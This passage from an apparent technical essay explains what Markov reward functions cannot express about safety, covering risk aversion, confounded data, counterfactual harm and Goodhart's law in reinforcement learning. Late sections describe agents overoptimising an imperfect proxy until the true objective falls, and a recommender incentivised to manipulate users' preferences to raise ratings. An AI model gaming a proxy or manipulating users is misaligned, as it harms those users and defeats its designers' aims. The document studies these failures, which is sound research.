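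Independence can fail when a hospital limits its robot to an average of 0.2 contacts per round. The hospital prefers a slow round with no contact to a fast round with one, because the fast round breaks the limit. Suppose that nine rounds in ten are free of contact whatever the robot does, and the choice affects only the tenth. The fast option then averages 0.1 contacts, which is within the limit, so the hospital prefers it. Under independence, the other nine rounds should not change the hospital's preference, because they are the same for both options.

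The indifference points in the driving audit depend on continuity, since each is a probability at which driving and parking are equally good. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) drop this assumption in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*. Under their "Safety First" axiom, any chance of a catastrophic outcome, however small, is worse than every safe alternative. No single number can represent this preference, so the agent needs two, one for safety and one for ordinary reward, and considers the second only when two options are equally safe.

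Few hospitals would want this, because it would require the robot never to deliver anything if staying parked were perfectly safe and each delivery had a one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone.

### Why the fifth axiom is different

Suppose bumping a patient once is worth −1, and bumping the same patient twice is worth −10 because the first bump left a wound. A Markov reward that gives the first bump −1 subtracts at most 1 more for the second, because γ cannot exceed 1, so the total is never worse than −2.

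Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, defend a similar axiom. They argue that if the present state contains everything needed to predict the future, it seems reasonable that it should also contain everything needed to compare possible futures. The patient is a counterexample. A robot's state can be enough to predict its next position perfectly without recording whom the robot has already hurt.

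Letting the reward depend on the whole history solves this problem. Bowling and colleagues show that a suitable reward then always exists if preferences satisfy the first four axioms. The reward for each step is the change that step makes to u. But a history-dependent reward does not help with incomparable values or with a harm that has no acceptable probability, because those preferences break one of the first four axioms.

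### Tasks that no Markov reward captures

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) consider a designer who can convey a task to a learning agent only through reward. The task may be a set of acceptable policies, or a ranking of policies, with some good, some bad and some to avoid strictly. It may also be a ranking of trajectories, the sequences of states and actions that actually occur, such as "reach the goal safely in under thirty steps, or at least a halfway point in under twenty". For each kind of task, they prove that there are cases no Markov reward captures.

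Their simplest interesting example has two states with two actions in each, and the agent should choose different actions in the two states. In hospital terms, suppose a cleaning robot visits room A and then room B, and can spray disinfectant in each. The hospital wants it to spray exactly one room, because an infection spreads if it sprays neither and fumes build up if it sprays both. The state records only which room the robot is in. Write a₁ and a₀ for the rewards for spraying and not spraying in room A, and b₁ and b₀ for the same in room B. Then

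(a₁ + b₀) + (a₀ + b₁) = (a₁ + b₁) + (a₀ + b₀)

The left side is the sum of the returns of the two acceptable policies, and the right side is the sum for the two unacceptable ones. Since the sums are equal, the acceptable policies cannot both have higher returns than both unacceptable ones. Discounting would only rescale the rewards for room B.

The designers have two easy solutions. They can add a variable for whether the robot has already sprayed, so that the reward in room B can depend on it. Or they can settle for one acceptable policy, such as spraying only room A, and reward that policy.

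Abel and colleagues also tested random sets of acceptable policies, 200 at a time, in small environments that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, so the examples are not isolated cases. However, random sets do not resemble human aims, so the tests do not measure how often designers run into the problem.

For a finite environment, their algorithms efficiently find a suitable reward or determine that none exists, but they require the transition probabilities and an explicit statement of the task. Knowing the environment also matters because a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

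### Several objectives, aversion to risk and keeping options open

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, apply a stricter standard, requiring the reward to rank all policies correctly, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy and the ranking of the others therefore matters. A Markov reward can always make one chosen policy the best if that policy picks a fixed action in each state. In a known environment, a reward can therefore produce even the best "safety first" policy, but it will generally misrank some of the worse policies that training may settle on.

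Skalse and Abate prove that a single reward can replace several objectives only if the aim amounts to a weighted sum of them. A single reward can therefore express "one point per delivery, minus ten per contact", but it generally cannot express the aim of making the least safe ward as safe as possible, or of meeting as many safety targets as possible. The exceptions are cases where such an aim reduces to a weighted sum, for example because the same ward is the least safe under every policy.

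Skalse and Abate's theorem on risk concerns a designer who already has a reward and wants the agent to be more cautious about large losses. Economists model this caution by applying a curved function to the total reward, or return, so that losing 100 is more than a hundred times as bad as losing 1. Skalse and Abate show that if two Markov rewards rank all sequences of states and actions in the same order, their returns differ only by a constant and a positive scale factor. So no second Markov reward can have a return that is the logarithm, square or exponential of the first reward's return.

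The theorem assumes a discount factor of at least 0.5, which nearly always holds in practice. It also covers every conceivable sequence, including those that cannot occur in the environment. In an environment where each state can be reached by only one route, the state determines the whole past, so the designer can apply any function to the total. But this requires detailed knowledge of the environment, and the resulting reward may not work in other environments.

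Skalse and Abate call a task modal if it depends on what remains possible, not just on what happens. An example is "you should always be able to return to the start", which an agent can obey without ever going back. In a known environment, designers can penalise every state from which the agent cannot return. But no single reward function can express a modal task in every environment, unless the task does not really depend on the environment. Skalse and Abate consider this a serious limitation, because the point of reinforcement learning is to pursue a task in an unknown environment.

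These results limit what a reward can express, but other training methods can sometimes do more. *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023) examines dynamic programming, which works out the best actions backwards from the last step. In problems of fixed length without discounting, this method can exactly optimise the average return and an exponential version that penalises risk, but no other measure of the return unless the state is enlarged. An agent can therefore learn to optimise the exponential version even though no Markov reward expresses it.

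### A certain small loss and a rare large one

Suppose one policy always loses 1 and another loses 100 with a probability of 1%. Most hospitals would prefer one to the other, but an agent that maximises expected return has no reason to, because both policies have an expected return of −1.

If the loss of 100 comes from a single recognisable event, such as falling down the stairs, the problem is easy to fix by raising that penalty to 200, which lowers the second policy's expected return to −2. A loss that builds up from ordinary steps is harder to handle. Suppose each contact gives a reward of −1. A robot on the corridor route makes exactly one contact per round. On the lobby route it usually makes none, but in one round in a hundred it gets caught in a crowd and makes 100 contacts. If the contacts all look alike in the state, doubling the penalty lowers both expected returns to −2.

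If the state also includes the number of contacts so far, the reward function can penalise the nth contact by 2n − 1. The penalty is 1 for the first contact, 3 for the second and 199 for the hundredth, so the total for n contacts is n². The corridor route still has an expected return of −1, but the lobby route now has an expected return of 0.01 × (−10,000) = −100.

The robot's behaviour within a round also changes. If each second of delay reduces the reward by 1, a robot with the original reward would wait at most one second to avoid a contact. With the new reward, after 50 contacts it would wait up to 101 seconds to avoid the next. No policy based on the original state could do this, because that state does not include the number of past contacts.

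Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, give the general recipe. They call the running total C the stock. The designer chooses a function f that says how good or bad each total is. Without discounting, the reward for a step is

f(Cₜ₊₁) − f(Cₜ)

These differences add up to f at the end minus f at the start, because the terms in between cancel. The example above uses f(C) = −C². A hospital that cares only about rounds with more than ten contacts could instead put the entire penalty on the eleventh contact.

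The same technique works for conditional value at risk, which is the average result over a chosen share of the worst cases. For the worst 1% of rounds, the average is −1 on the corridor route and −100 on the lobby route. According to *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026), Bäuerle and Ott introduced the running total in 2011 to optimise this measure. An algorithm can then search only policies that use the state and the total, instead of all policies that use the full history.

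### What a richer state rescues and what it costs

A defender of the reward hypothesis can reply that all these failures occur because the state leaves out relevant information. This is true of the wounded patient, the two rooms and the crowded lobby, where the state omitted a fact about the past. It is also true of the child and the carton, if a sensor can tell them apart.

A hospital might accept only policies with no chance of exceeding ten contacts, and consider all others equally unacceptable. Ávila Pires and colleagues show that no reward can express an aim of this form, even with the running total in the state. Expected return changes in proportion to probability, so if a 1% chance of a bad round is worse than none, a 2% chance must be worse still. Their method can optimise such an aim in problems of fixed length, because it tracks the whole distribution of returns. Counterfactual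 harm is also difficult to express as a reward, because it depends on events that did not happen.

A richer state also makes learning harder. If a robot has 10,000 possible states and can make up to 100 contacts, adding the contact count to the state produces about a million combinations. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) keeps the computation manageable by restricting the running values to a limited set of levels. Feedback can also become rare when the aim is conditional value at risk, as *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) notes, and the agent then struggles to learn which actions mattered.

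In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, Vamplew and Foale (2026) identify a drawback that earlier work had overlooked. An ordinary agent no longer needs its reward once it is trained, but an agent that acts on a running total of its reward has to keep receiving it. For example, suppose a robot is trained in a laboratory where motion-capture cameras count its contacts. In a hospital without those cameras, it cannot tell how many contacts it has already made.

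In an example from Vamplew and Foale, chance gives 4 points to one of two objectives, and the agent then chooses which objective gets another 4. Its score is the lower of the two totals. If it knows where the first points went, it always scores 4. If not, it chooses correctly half the time and averages 2. A learned model of the reward does not help, since it predicts the average of 2 points for each objective. If the agent also has a safe option worth 3 on both objectives, it should take that option whenever it cannot see the real rewards. Vamplew and Foale therefore recommend training the agent with the same learned model it will use after deployment.

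The main limit on the reply is that someone has to know which facts to include in the state. A complete record of the hospital robot's original state, even one kept for years, would still contain no information about a child. Similarly, the count of contacts was useful only because someone had decided that 100 contacts in one round are worse than one contact in each of 100 rounds.

Raw video would show the child even if nobody had thought to list children. But a person, or a model trained on people's judgements, would still have to recognise the child and assign a larger penalty.

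Bowling and colleagues extend their theorem to designers who supply the agent's reward and observe more than it does. The extension shows that a suitable reward can exist in terms of what the designers observe. But if the robot's own state is the same for a child and a carton, it still cannot follow the policy "wait for children but nudge cartons".

### "No reward could" and "this reward does not"

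The claim that no reward could express a risk is stronger than the claim that the reward someone wrote does not express it. The theorems support the stronger claim only for a particular definition of the state, set of environments and standard of success, and changing any of these can change the answer. In the two-room example, no reward separates the acceptable policies from the others when the state records only the room, but one does when the state also records past spraying.

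The failures in the driving audit mostly support the second claim. No theorem ruled out a bigger penalty for damage in the CARLA reward, for example. A designer who blames such a failure on the limits of reward functions may turn to a more complicated method when calculating the indifference point would have been enough.

The theorems concern whether a reward function exists that matches people's preferences, which is a different matter from the claim by Villalobos-Arias and colleagues about external attributes. A suitable reward can exist even if their claim is true. If the state distinguishes a child from a carton and the designers set penalties of −1,000 for the child and −1 for the carton, the robot has reason to protect the child. Someone who sees only the formal problem still cannot tell whether −1,000 stands for an injured child or an expensive vase.

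## Causal analysis of what a Markov decision process leaves out

An MDP contains the effects of the agent's actions, so Villalobos-Arias and colleagues go too far when they claim that formulating a problem as reinforcement learning loses cause and effect. It leaves out what caused a particular harm, what would have happened otherwise, and the route by which an effect came about. The MDP may also be wrong about the effects of actions if a hidden variable influenced the data.

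### The effects that an MDP keeps

The transition probability T(s, a, s′) is a causal quantity because it does not depend on why the agent takes action a. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) treats transition probabilities as the results of intervening in a structural causal model to set the state and the action from outside.

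Suppose the hospital robot touches something on 8% of its passes through a ward at full speed and on 2% at half speed. Driving at full speed then causes six extra contacts per hundred passes. Chaining transitions together also shows how a whole policy, such as always taking the lobby route, affects any event the state records. An agent needs no other causal knowledge to maximise its expected return.

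In a deterministic environment, T can even be used to work out what would have happened if the robot had acted differently. If passing on the right always leads to the same result, then passing on the right would have had that result. Such questions are difficult only when outcomes are partly random.

### Hidden variables in recorded data

An agent that tries out actions for itself can estimate their effects, provided nothing hidden carries over from one step to the next. Learning from records of other people's decisions is riskier. The nurses who slow the hospital robot down for children are an example. Suppose their log leaves out whether children were nearby, and the true figures are these:

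| | Share of rounds | Nurses choose half speed | Contact at half speed | Contact at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children nearby | 50% | 90% | 10% | 30% |
| No children nearby | 50% | 10% | 1% | 3% |

Children are nearby on most of the slow rounds, so the robot touches something on 9.1% of slow rounds in the log and 5.7% of fast ones. But it would touch something on 5.5% of rounds if it always drove slowly, and on 16.5% if it always drove fast. An agent trained on the log to avoid contact would learn to speed up, even with a million more rounds of the same kind.

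Statisticians call a hidden variable of this kind a confounder. Ashton (2020), in *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning*, summarises 2016 work by Zhang and Bareinboim on MDPs with confounders. They found that learning methods for MDPs did not distinguish passively collected data from data on the agent's own interventions, and had no guarantee of finding the best policy. Ashton's own experiment, with a simulated barometer, produced a related mistake.

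Confounding differs from partial observability, in which the agent sees too little. A robot that cannot detect children but picks its own speed at random would learn the rates of 5.5% and 16.5%, which are crude but correct averages. The designers could repair the log by recording whether children are nearby. They could also have the robot choose its speed at random on some rounds, though this might be dangerous.

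### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

Even an accurate transition function T can leave out a difference that doctors care about. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients recover, but doctors systematically favour treatment 1, which never kills anyone who would otherwise have lived.

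To work out who would have lived, Richens and colleagues build a structural causal model with three independent traits. Half of the patients are robust and recover without treatment, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. Treatment 1 fails only in patients who are resistant and not robust, while treatment 2 kills everyone who is allergic. Out of 100 patients:

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
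|---|---|---|
| Recover, and would have recovered untreated | 50 | 40 |
| Recover, but would have died untreated | 30 | 40 |
| Die, and would have died untreated | 20 | 10 |
| Die, but would have recovered untreated | 0 | 10 |

In an MDP with the states "ill", "recovered" and "dead", the probability of moving from "ill" to "recovered" is 0.8 for either treatment. Any reward that depends only on the patient's outcome therefore gives both treatments the same expected return.

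A designer could add a state for deaths from an allergic reaction and penalise it. The penalty would steer the agent towards treatment 1, but it would count 20 deaths per hundred patients instead of 10, because half of the allergic patients would have died of the disease anyway. An allergy test before treatment would be more useful. The agent could then give treatment 1 to allergic patients and treatment 2 to everyone else, which would raise recovery to 96% and harm nobody. A richer state can therefore remove the problem without counterfactual reasoning, but only if someone can measure the relevant trait in time.

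### A measure of counterfactual harm

Richens and colleagues give a formula for counterfactual harm. They write the default action as ā, and it need not be doing nothing. If the agent takes action a in context x and the outcome is y, the harm is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

where the sum runs over y*, the outcomes that the default could have produced for the same person. U is that person's utility, a number for how well off they are. The maximum means that only outcomes better than the actual one count.

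For the two treatments, let U be 1 for survival and 0 for death, and let the default be no treatment. A patient who dies after treatment 2 had a 50% chance of being robust, so the expected harm to that patient is 0.5. One in five patients given treatment 2 dies, so its expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The expected harm of treatment 1 is 0, because nobody who dies after it would have lived untreated.

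Benefit is defined like harm, but counts only cases where the person ends up better off than under the default. Richens and colleagues prove that an action's expected utility exceeds that of the default by its expected benefit minus its expected harm. This difference is 0.3 for both treatments (0.3 − 0 for treatment 1 and 0.4 − 0.1 for treatment 2). An agent that maximises expected utility is therefore willing to harm one more patient whenever it can save one more.

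Replacing U with U − λh makes the agent more averse to harm, by an amount that λ sets. With λ = 1, treatment 1 still scores 0.8 and treatment 2 drops to 0.7.

### Why a fixed factual objective can fail

A factual objective, such as the discounted return of an MDP, depends only on what happened, not on what would have happened otherwise. Richens and colleagues call an action strictly harmful if another action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. Maximising the expected value of U − λh, where U is utility, h is harm and λ is the degree of harm aversion, never leads to a strictly harmful action if λ is positive. By their Theorem 4, for every factual objective there is some environment in which maximising it leads to a strictly harmful action.

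The proof constructs environments that differ in harm but have identical outcome statistics. Suppose 80% of patients recover with either treatment A or treatment B. In one hospital, everyone who dies after A would have died untreated, while half of those who die after B would have lived without it. The expected harm is 0 for A and 0.1 for B, so the agent should choose A. In another hospital, B has the same effects, but everyone who dies after A would have lived untreated. The expected harm of A is then 0.2, so the agent should choose B.

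A factual objective gives each treatment the same average score in both hospitals, because the treatment leads to the same outcomes equally often in both. An agent that maximises this score makes a strictly harmful choice in the second hospital if A scores higher, and in the first if B does. If the scores are equal, the objective permits the wrong choice in both. Retraining in the new hospital does not help, because the objective and the outcome data are the same as before.

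The theorem assumes that someone has fixed a default action. It also assumes that the person's utility depends on the outcome for the default and at least two other actions, meaning that the best result of each is better than the worst result of the others. A patient who would rather die treated than live untreated does not meet this condition. Finally, there must be no confounders, and the change in the environment must affect how outcomes arise while the objective stays fixed.

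Theorem 4 allows a reward function to work in the environment it was designed for. Harm is a number assigned to an action and its outcome, so a designer who knows the causal model can calculate it and subtract it from the reward. In the first hospital this means an extra penalty for deaths after B, and in the second a larger one for deaths after A. An MDP can therefore include a penalty for counterfactual harm, but nobody can use T to calculate that penalty or to tell when it has become wrong.

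The theorem also doesn't estimate how likely such a change is or how much harm would follow. The proof uses environments in which the actions have exactly equal expected utility, which is probably rare in practice.

### An investment assistant and a drug dose

Designers often make agents cautious by penalising variance, and Richens and colleagues show how this can go wrong. In their example, Alice has invested $80 and expects an average return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by any number up to 20, cancel it and return the $80, or make a trade that is certain to add $10.

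An assistant that maximises the expected return multiplies the investment by 20. If it also penalises variance, it either changes the size of the investment or cancels it, depending on the penalty. The clever trade can only help Alice, but this assistant never makes it, because the penalty also covers market swings that would have happened anyway. An assistant that penalises counterfactual harm, with leaving the investment alone as the default, makes the clever trade once the penalty weight λ exceeds about 12. Below that, it multiplies the investment by 20.

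A more realistic test uses aripiprazole, a drug for schizophrenia and related conditions. Richens and colleagues used a published model of how the dose affects symptoms, fitted to several clinical trials, and measured harm relative to a dose of zero. The dose with the largest average improvement is 19.3 mg a day, and with λ = 100 the best dose falls to 17.3 mg. A somewhat lower dose reduces expected harm by 90% and the average improvement by only 2%. Halving the expected harm reduces the average improvement by 0.2%.

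These percentages make the gain look larger than it is. With the parameters Richens and colleagues print, their formula gives an average improvement of 10.4 points on the symptom scale at 19.3 mg, and an expected harm of about 0.005 points. They describe neglecting harm as an example of Goodhart's law that often leads to extreme harm, but here there is very little harm to remove. Their utility also covers only symptoms, so a patient whose symptoms improve but who has severe side effects does not count as harmed.

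The example is better evidence for the theorem than for the size of the problem. In the original model, a penalty on variance also leads to lower and less harmful doses. Richens and colleagues then assume that untreated patients vary widely and that higher doses reduce this variation. Under these assumptions, the same penalty leads to a dose that is less effective and more harmful than the one that maximises average improvement.

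### Choosing the default

The amount of harm depends on the default, which the MDP does not determine. Suppose a patient with the disease goes untreated and dies. If a passer-by with no duty of care failed to treat them, the natural default is no treatment, and the harm is zero. For a doctor whose guidelines required treatment 1, the natural default is that treatment. Leaving patients untreated then has an expected harm of 0.3, because treatment 1 would have saved 30 in every hundred.

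Richens and colleagues regard this flexibility as an advantage. Medical researchers also have to choose what to compare a treatment with, such as a placebo or standard care, because the definition of a treatment effect does not specify which to use. Richens and colleagues also reject the idea that the default action must be morally right or harmless. The default causes no harm only in the trivial sense that it is no worse than itself.

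The choice can still determine who is responsible. In an example from *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022), a self-driving car on a motorway detects a stationary car eight seconds ahead. It is supposed to give its driver, Bob, ten seconds to take over, but there isn't enough time, so it steers into the safety fence. Bob is injured, though much less badly than he would have been in a collision with the stationary car.

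If the default is to carry on driving, the car has not harmed Bob. But Bob argues that if the car had alerted him, he could have swerved round the obstacle without injury. If the default is to alert him, whether the car harmed him depends on what he would have done in those eight seconds. A manufacturer and an injured driver have reasons to prefer different defaults, so a regulator would probably want to choose the default before an accident.

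### A rival definition of harm

Beckers and colleagues use a default utility, the level of well-being a person could expect, instead of a default action. They define an action as harming someone if it leaves them below that default and if taking it rather than some alternative caused that outcome rather than a better one. The amount of harm is the gap between the actual utility and the lower of the default utility and the better outcome's utility. If several alternatives qualify, the largest gap counts.

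Beckers and colleagues also use a more elaborate test of causation. The simple test is whether the outcome would have been different without the action. It fails when another cause would have produced the same outcome. For example, suppose a military drone bombs a refugee camp that rebels were about to attack, killing people who would have died anyway. Most people would say that the drone harmed them. The more elaborate test handles such cases by allowing some other facts, such as the rebels not having attacked, to be held fixed while the action changes.

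Under the definition in *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022), treatment 1 harms 16% of patients and treatment 2 harms 20%, whereas the other definition gives 0 and 10%. The 16% are the patients who die after treatment 1 but would have survived treatment 2. The 20% matches everyone whom treatment 2 kills, including those whom the disease would have killed anyway. Both definitions rank treatment 1 as less harmful, but a designer who penalised harm would find a gap of 4 percentage points between the treatments under the definition in *Quantifying Harm* and 10 under the other.

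Beckers and colleagues object that Richens and colleagues rely on the simple test of causation, compare each treatment only with no treatment, and take the untreated outcome as the default. Richens and colleagues reply that medicine usually assesses a drug's harms against a placebo. A drug that works less well than another for some patients is less beneficial to them, but few doctors would call it harmful.

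They also offer a counterexample to the rival definition. A soldier is drowning while two enemy sharpshooters watch. One will shoot only if an officer attempts a rescue, and the other only if he does not. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier dies, as he would have if the officer had attempted a rescue. The rival definition allows us to hold fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire. A rescue would then have succeeded, so the definition implies that the officer harmed the soldier, which seems wrong.

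For reinforcement learning, the most serious difference may be the amount of computation required. The rival definition requires searching through the possible actions and the facts one might hold fixed, which is feasible only for small models. Richens and colleagues point out that it cannot handle even their drug example, where the dose can take any value. But a definition that is easier to compute is not necessarily closer to what courts or patients mean by harm.

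### What data can establish about harm

Both definitions require a causal model, and data on outcomes cannot identify one. No patient can both take a treatment and go without it, so nobody observes the two outcomes together. For either treatment, the share of patients who die after taking it but would have lived without it could be anything from 0 to 20%, based on the recovery rates alone.

Richens and colleagues suggest using the upper limit of harm when the causal model is unknown. This guarantees at least the intended degree of caution, but it can make the agent reject beneficial treatments. With λ = 2 and an assumed harm of 0.2, each treatment scores 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, while leaving patients untreated scores 0.5. The agent would therefore treat no one, although treatment 1 saves 30 patients in a hundred and harms none.

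Lally and colleagues calculate such limits for MDPs. A causal model for an MDP assigns a probability to every possible pattern of responses, where a pattern lists where each action would lead from each state. With four states and three actions, there are 4¹², or about 17 million, patterns. Their formulas avoid searching through these patterns and also allow for errors in the estimate of T.

Without added assumptions, the limits on a probability are often 0 and 1, which rule out nothing. One assumption used to get useful limits is that observing an outcome cannot make that outcome less likely in the imagined alternative.

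Many earlier methods pick one causal model that fits T. Lally and colleagues tested the popular Gumbel-max model by asking how well its recommended changes would do if the true causal model were the least favourable one. In Frozen Lake, a standard grid world, these changes averaged a return of −4.8. Their own method averaged 34.6, compared with 34.7 for a version that knew T exactly. Picking a convenient causal model can therefore lead to poor returns even when T is nearly right.

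Another approach is to represent the missing information as a single number and vary it. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the correlation between a patient's outcomes under two treatments. Suppose the outcomes average 6 and 5, and both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If they are uncorrelated, 24% of patients would do worse on the better treatment than on the other. This falls to 16% if the correlation is 0.5, and to zero if it is perfect. The data would look the same in all three cases, so Li and colleagues recommend checking a plausible range of correlations.

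Designers can also assume that hidden factors can be inferred from the past. *Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing* (2025) concerns how an agent would have treated someone if their sensitive attribute, such as race or sex, had been different. Its definition requires that a person's history fully determine the relevant random influences on their earlier states and rewards. This makes the question answerable, but few medical or criminal records are that informative.

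Simulators are the main exception because they generate their own random numbers. A designer can replay a crash with the same numbers and a different action, and see directly whether the crash still happens. Driving and robotics researchers who already train in simulation could measure counterfactual harm this way, but the result would apply to real roads only if the simulator reproduced the real causes of accidents.

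*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) also uses the definition to study what an agent believes. It defines the harm an AI expects from a decision as the extra utility that a default decision would have produced. The paper proves that the AI's outward behaviour limits what these expectations can be, so an observer can infer them approximately.

### Harm over a sequence of actions

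Richens and colleagues extend their measure to MDPs by subtracting a harm penalty at every step. Each transition then contributes

R(s, a, s′) − λh(s, a, s′)

to the return, where h compares the reward the agent received with the reward it would have received for the default action in the same state. The default can come from a whole policy, such as the standard treatment rules for patients with a given history. Ordinary learning methods can then maximise the new return.

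Li and colleagues use a similar method, but penalise the probability of harm instead of its amount. They tested it on records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients over 60 months, with four possible drug combinations, one of which was the default. A policy that ignored harm had an average outcome of 6.06 and an estimated harm rate of 26.8%. With a moderate penalty and an assumed correlation of zero, the harm rate fell to 8.1% and the average outcome to 5.11.

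This is a drop in outcome of about 16%, far more than in the drug-dose example, so avoiding harm can lower the outcome considerably. Both policies did better on both measures than the treatment decisions in the data, which had an average outcome of 3.35 and a harm rate of 38.3%. The estimates depend on the records containing every confounder. They also show less about the unknown correlation than they might, because Li and colleagues presumably varied it only in training. The harm rate for the policy that ignored harm is 26.8% whatever correlation they assumed, although their formula makes it depend on the correlation.

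A penalty at each step can miss delayed harm. Suppose the hospital robot wedges a fire door open, which has no immediate effect on its reward. An hour later, smoke comes through the door and injures a patient, whatever the robot does at that point. The default action would have led to the same immediate reward when the robot wedged the door, and to the same injury when the smoke arrived, so the penalty is zero both times even though the robot caused the injury.

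Catching such cases requires comparing whole sequences of actions. Lally and colleagues take a run that went badly and look for the fewest changes to its actions that would have raised the expected return above a chosen threshold. The changes have to work for every value of the unknown probabilities within their limits. The method is meant to explain past failures rather than train agents, but it comes close to identifying which actions caused a bad result.

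In one example, an agent in a grid world walked into a fire. If it had changed one early action and moved back towards the start, it would mostly have avoided the fire but never reached its goal. If it had changed two actions, including the step that led into the fire, it would have reached the goal more than 60% of the time. Which actions are to blame therefore depends on whether success means avoiding the fire or reaching the goal.

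### By which route an effect came about

An MDP treats the next state as a single result of the current state and action, so it gives the total effect of an action but not the steps that produced it. A causal influence diagram adds these steps in a graph of the agent's decisions, the other variables in its environment and the measure of its success, with arrows from each cause to its direct effects.

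Designers can use such a diagram to reward an agent for only some of its effects. Richens and colleagues discuss one such method, path-specific objectives, which Farquhar, Carey and Everitt proposed in 2022. In their example, an agent's action affects a user's feedback both directly and by changing the user's preferences, so an agent that maximises feedback has a reason to manipulate the user. The path-specific objective leaves out the part of the effect that goes through the user's preferences.

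For example, suppose one recommendation raises a user's rating by 1 point because it is useful and by another 3 because it makes the user easier to please. Another raises the rating by 2 points through usefulness alone. The first recommendation scores higher under an ordinary objective, by 4 points to 2, but lower under the path-specific objective, by 1 point to 2. To calculate the path-specific scores, the designers need to know how the user would have rated each recommendation with unchanged preferences, which they cannot learn from the ratings alone.

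A path-specific objective is still indifferent to harm, because it weighs losses and gains equally along the permitted paths. Richens and colleagues propose combining it with a path-specific version of their harm measure. An agent could then be strongly averse to hurting people directly and less averse to harm that occurs through other people's choices.

Designers who want to do this need to know much more than an MDP contains. They need to know which variables affect which others, and enough about those effects to estimate or bound the counterfactual outcomes. They must also choose a utility, a default and the causal paths that count.

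A causal model does not determine which routes should count. Richens and colleagues illustrate this with two cases from the philosophical literature. In one, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which prevents a more skilful thief, Eve, from stealing $2. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who is too far away to stop her, shoots Bob so that he dies painlessly.

The two cases have the same causal model with different labels, since in both Alice does something bad to Bob that prevents something worse. Yet most people would say that Alice harmed Bob by stealing from him, and many would say that she did not harm him by shooting him. To match these judgements, one has to ignore Eve's prevented action in the first case and include it in the second. Whether to include it depends on what the variables stand for, so someone who knows that has to decide.

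## Theorems on optimising an imperfect reward

Few designers have a causal model, an agreed default and a complete account of what people value, so most train their agents on a proxy that leaves something out. The harm from this omission may grow during training even though the proxy stays the same, because training changes how often the agent takes each action in each situation. If a proxy is wrong only about behaviour that an untrained agent rarely shows, the error does little harm until training makes that behaviour common.

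### The region of possible policies

The occupancy measure of a policy is a list of how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted like later rewards:

η(s, a) = Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a), summed over all steps t

To get the expected return, multiply each reward by how often the policy earns it:

J = Σ R(s, a) η(s, a), summed over all states and actions

Return is therefore linear in the visits. One extra contact per round at −10 lowers it by 10, whatever else the robot does.

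Suppose each delivery round takes the hospital robot once through a storage corridor and once through the lobby, and it drives either fast or slowly in each. Let x be the share of corridor trips it drives fast, and y the share of lobby trips it drives fast. These two numbers determine how often it drives at each speed in each place, so the possible policies fill a square. The corners are the four policies that never randomise, such as "always fast in the corridor, always slow in the lobby".

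*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) builds on the fact that every finite MDP has a region like this. The region has flat sides and up to |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions, and every corner is a policy that picks a fixed action in each state. It is convex, meaning a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. For example, if a robot tosses a coin before each round to choose between two policies, its average visits are halfway between theirs.

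### A path that hits a side and turns

Suppose the proxy counts time saved, with 2 points for a fast trip through the corridor and 1 for a fast trip through the lobby. Driving fast in the lobby also bruises more visitors, which the robot's state does not record. If the hospital puts the cost of the extra bruises at 2 points per fast trip, then

proxy = 2x + y

true objective = 2x − y

An untrained robot picks its speed at random, so it starts in the middle of the square. Karwowski and colleagues consider training by steepest ascent, which moves the policy in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. Here, x rises twice as fast as y. The true objective rises too, because the time saved in the corridor outweighs the bruises in the lobby.

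Eventually the robot always drives fast in the corridor, so x cannot rise further and the path has reached a side of the square. The proxy can now rise only if the robot drives fast in the lobby more often. The path turns and runs along that side, and the true objective falls.

| | Start | Where the path turns | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast corridor trips (x) | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Fast lobby trips (y) | 50% | 75% | 100% |
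| Proxy | 1.5 | 2.75 | 3 |
| True objective | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1 |

Whether this can happen depends on the angle between the directions in which the two objectives rise fastest, which is 53° here. If the angle is below 90° and training starts inside the region, the true objective always rises during the first stretch. Along this side, it can fall only if the angle is more than about 27°. If the extra bruises subtracted half a point per fast trip instead of 2, the angle would be about 13° and the true objective would rise throughout training.

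Larger problems have many sides, and the path can turn many times. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy reward gained per unit of distance never increases along the path. Later stretches therefore point further away from the proxy's direction, which leaves more room for the true objective to fall. This is how they explain why more training makes Goodhart's law more likely to apply.

They tested this on grid worlds and other small artificial environments, using pairs of random rewards and mixtures of the two. The true return peaked and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. Real designers do not pick proxies at random, so this shows that the effect is common in MDPs but doesn't show how often it happens in practice. The experiments also used exact algorithms for small problems, and neural networks may follow steepest ascent only roughly.

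### A rule for stopping early

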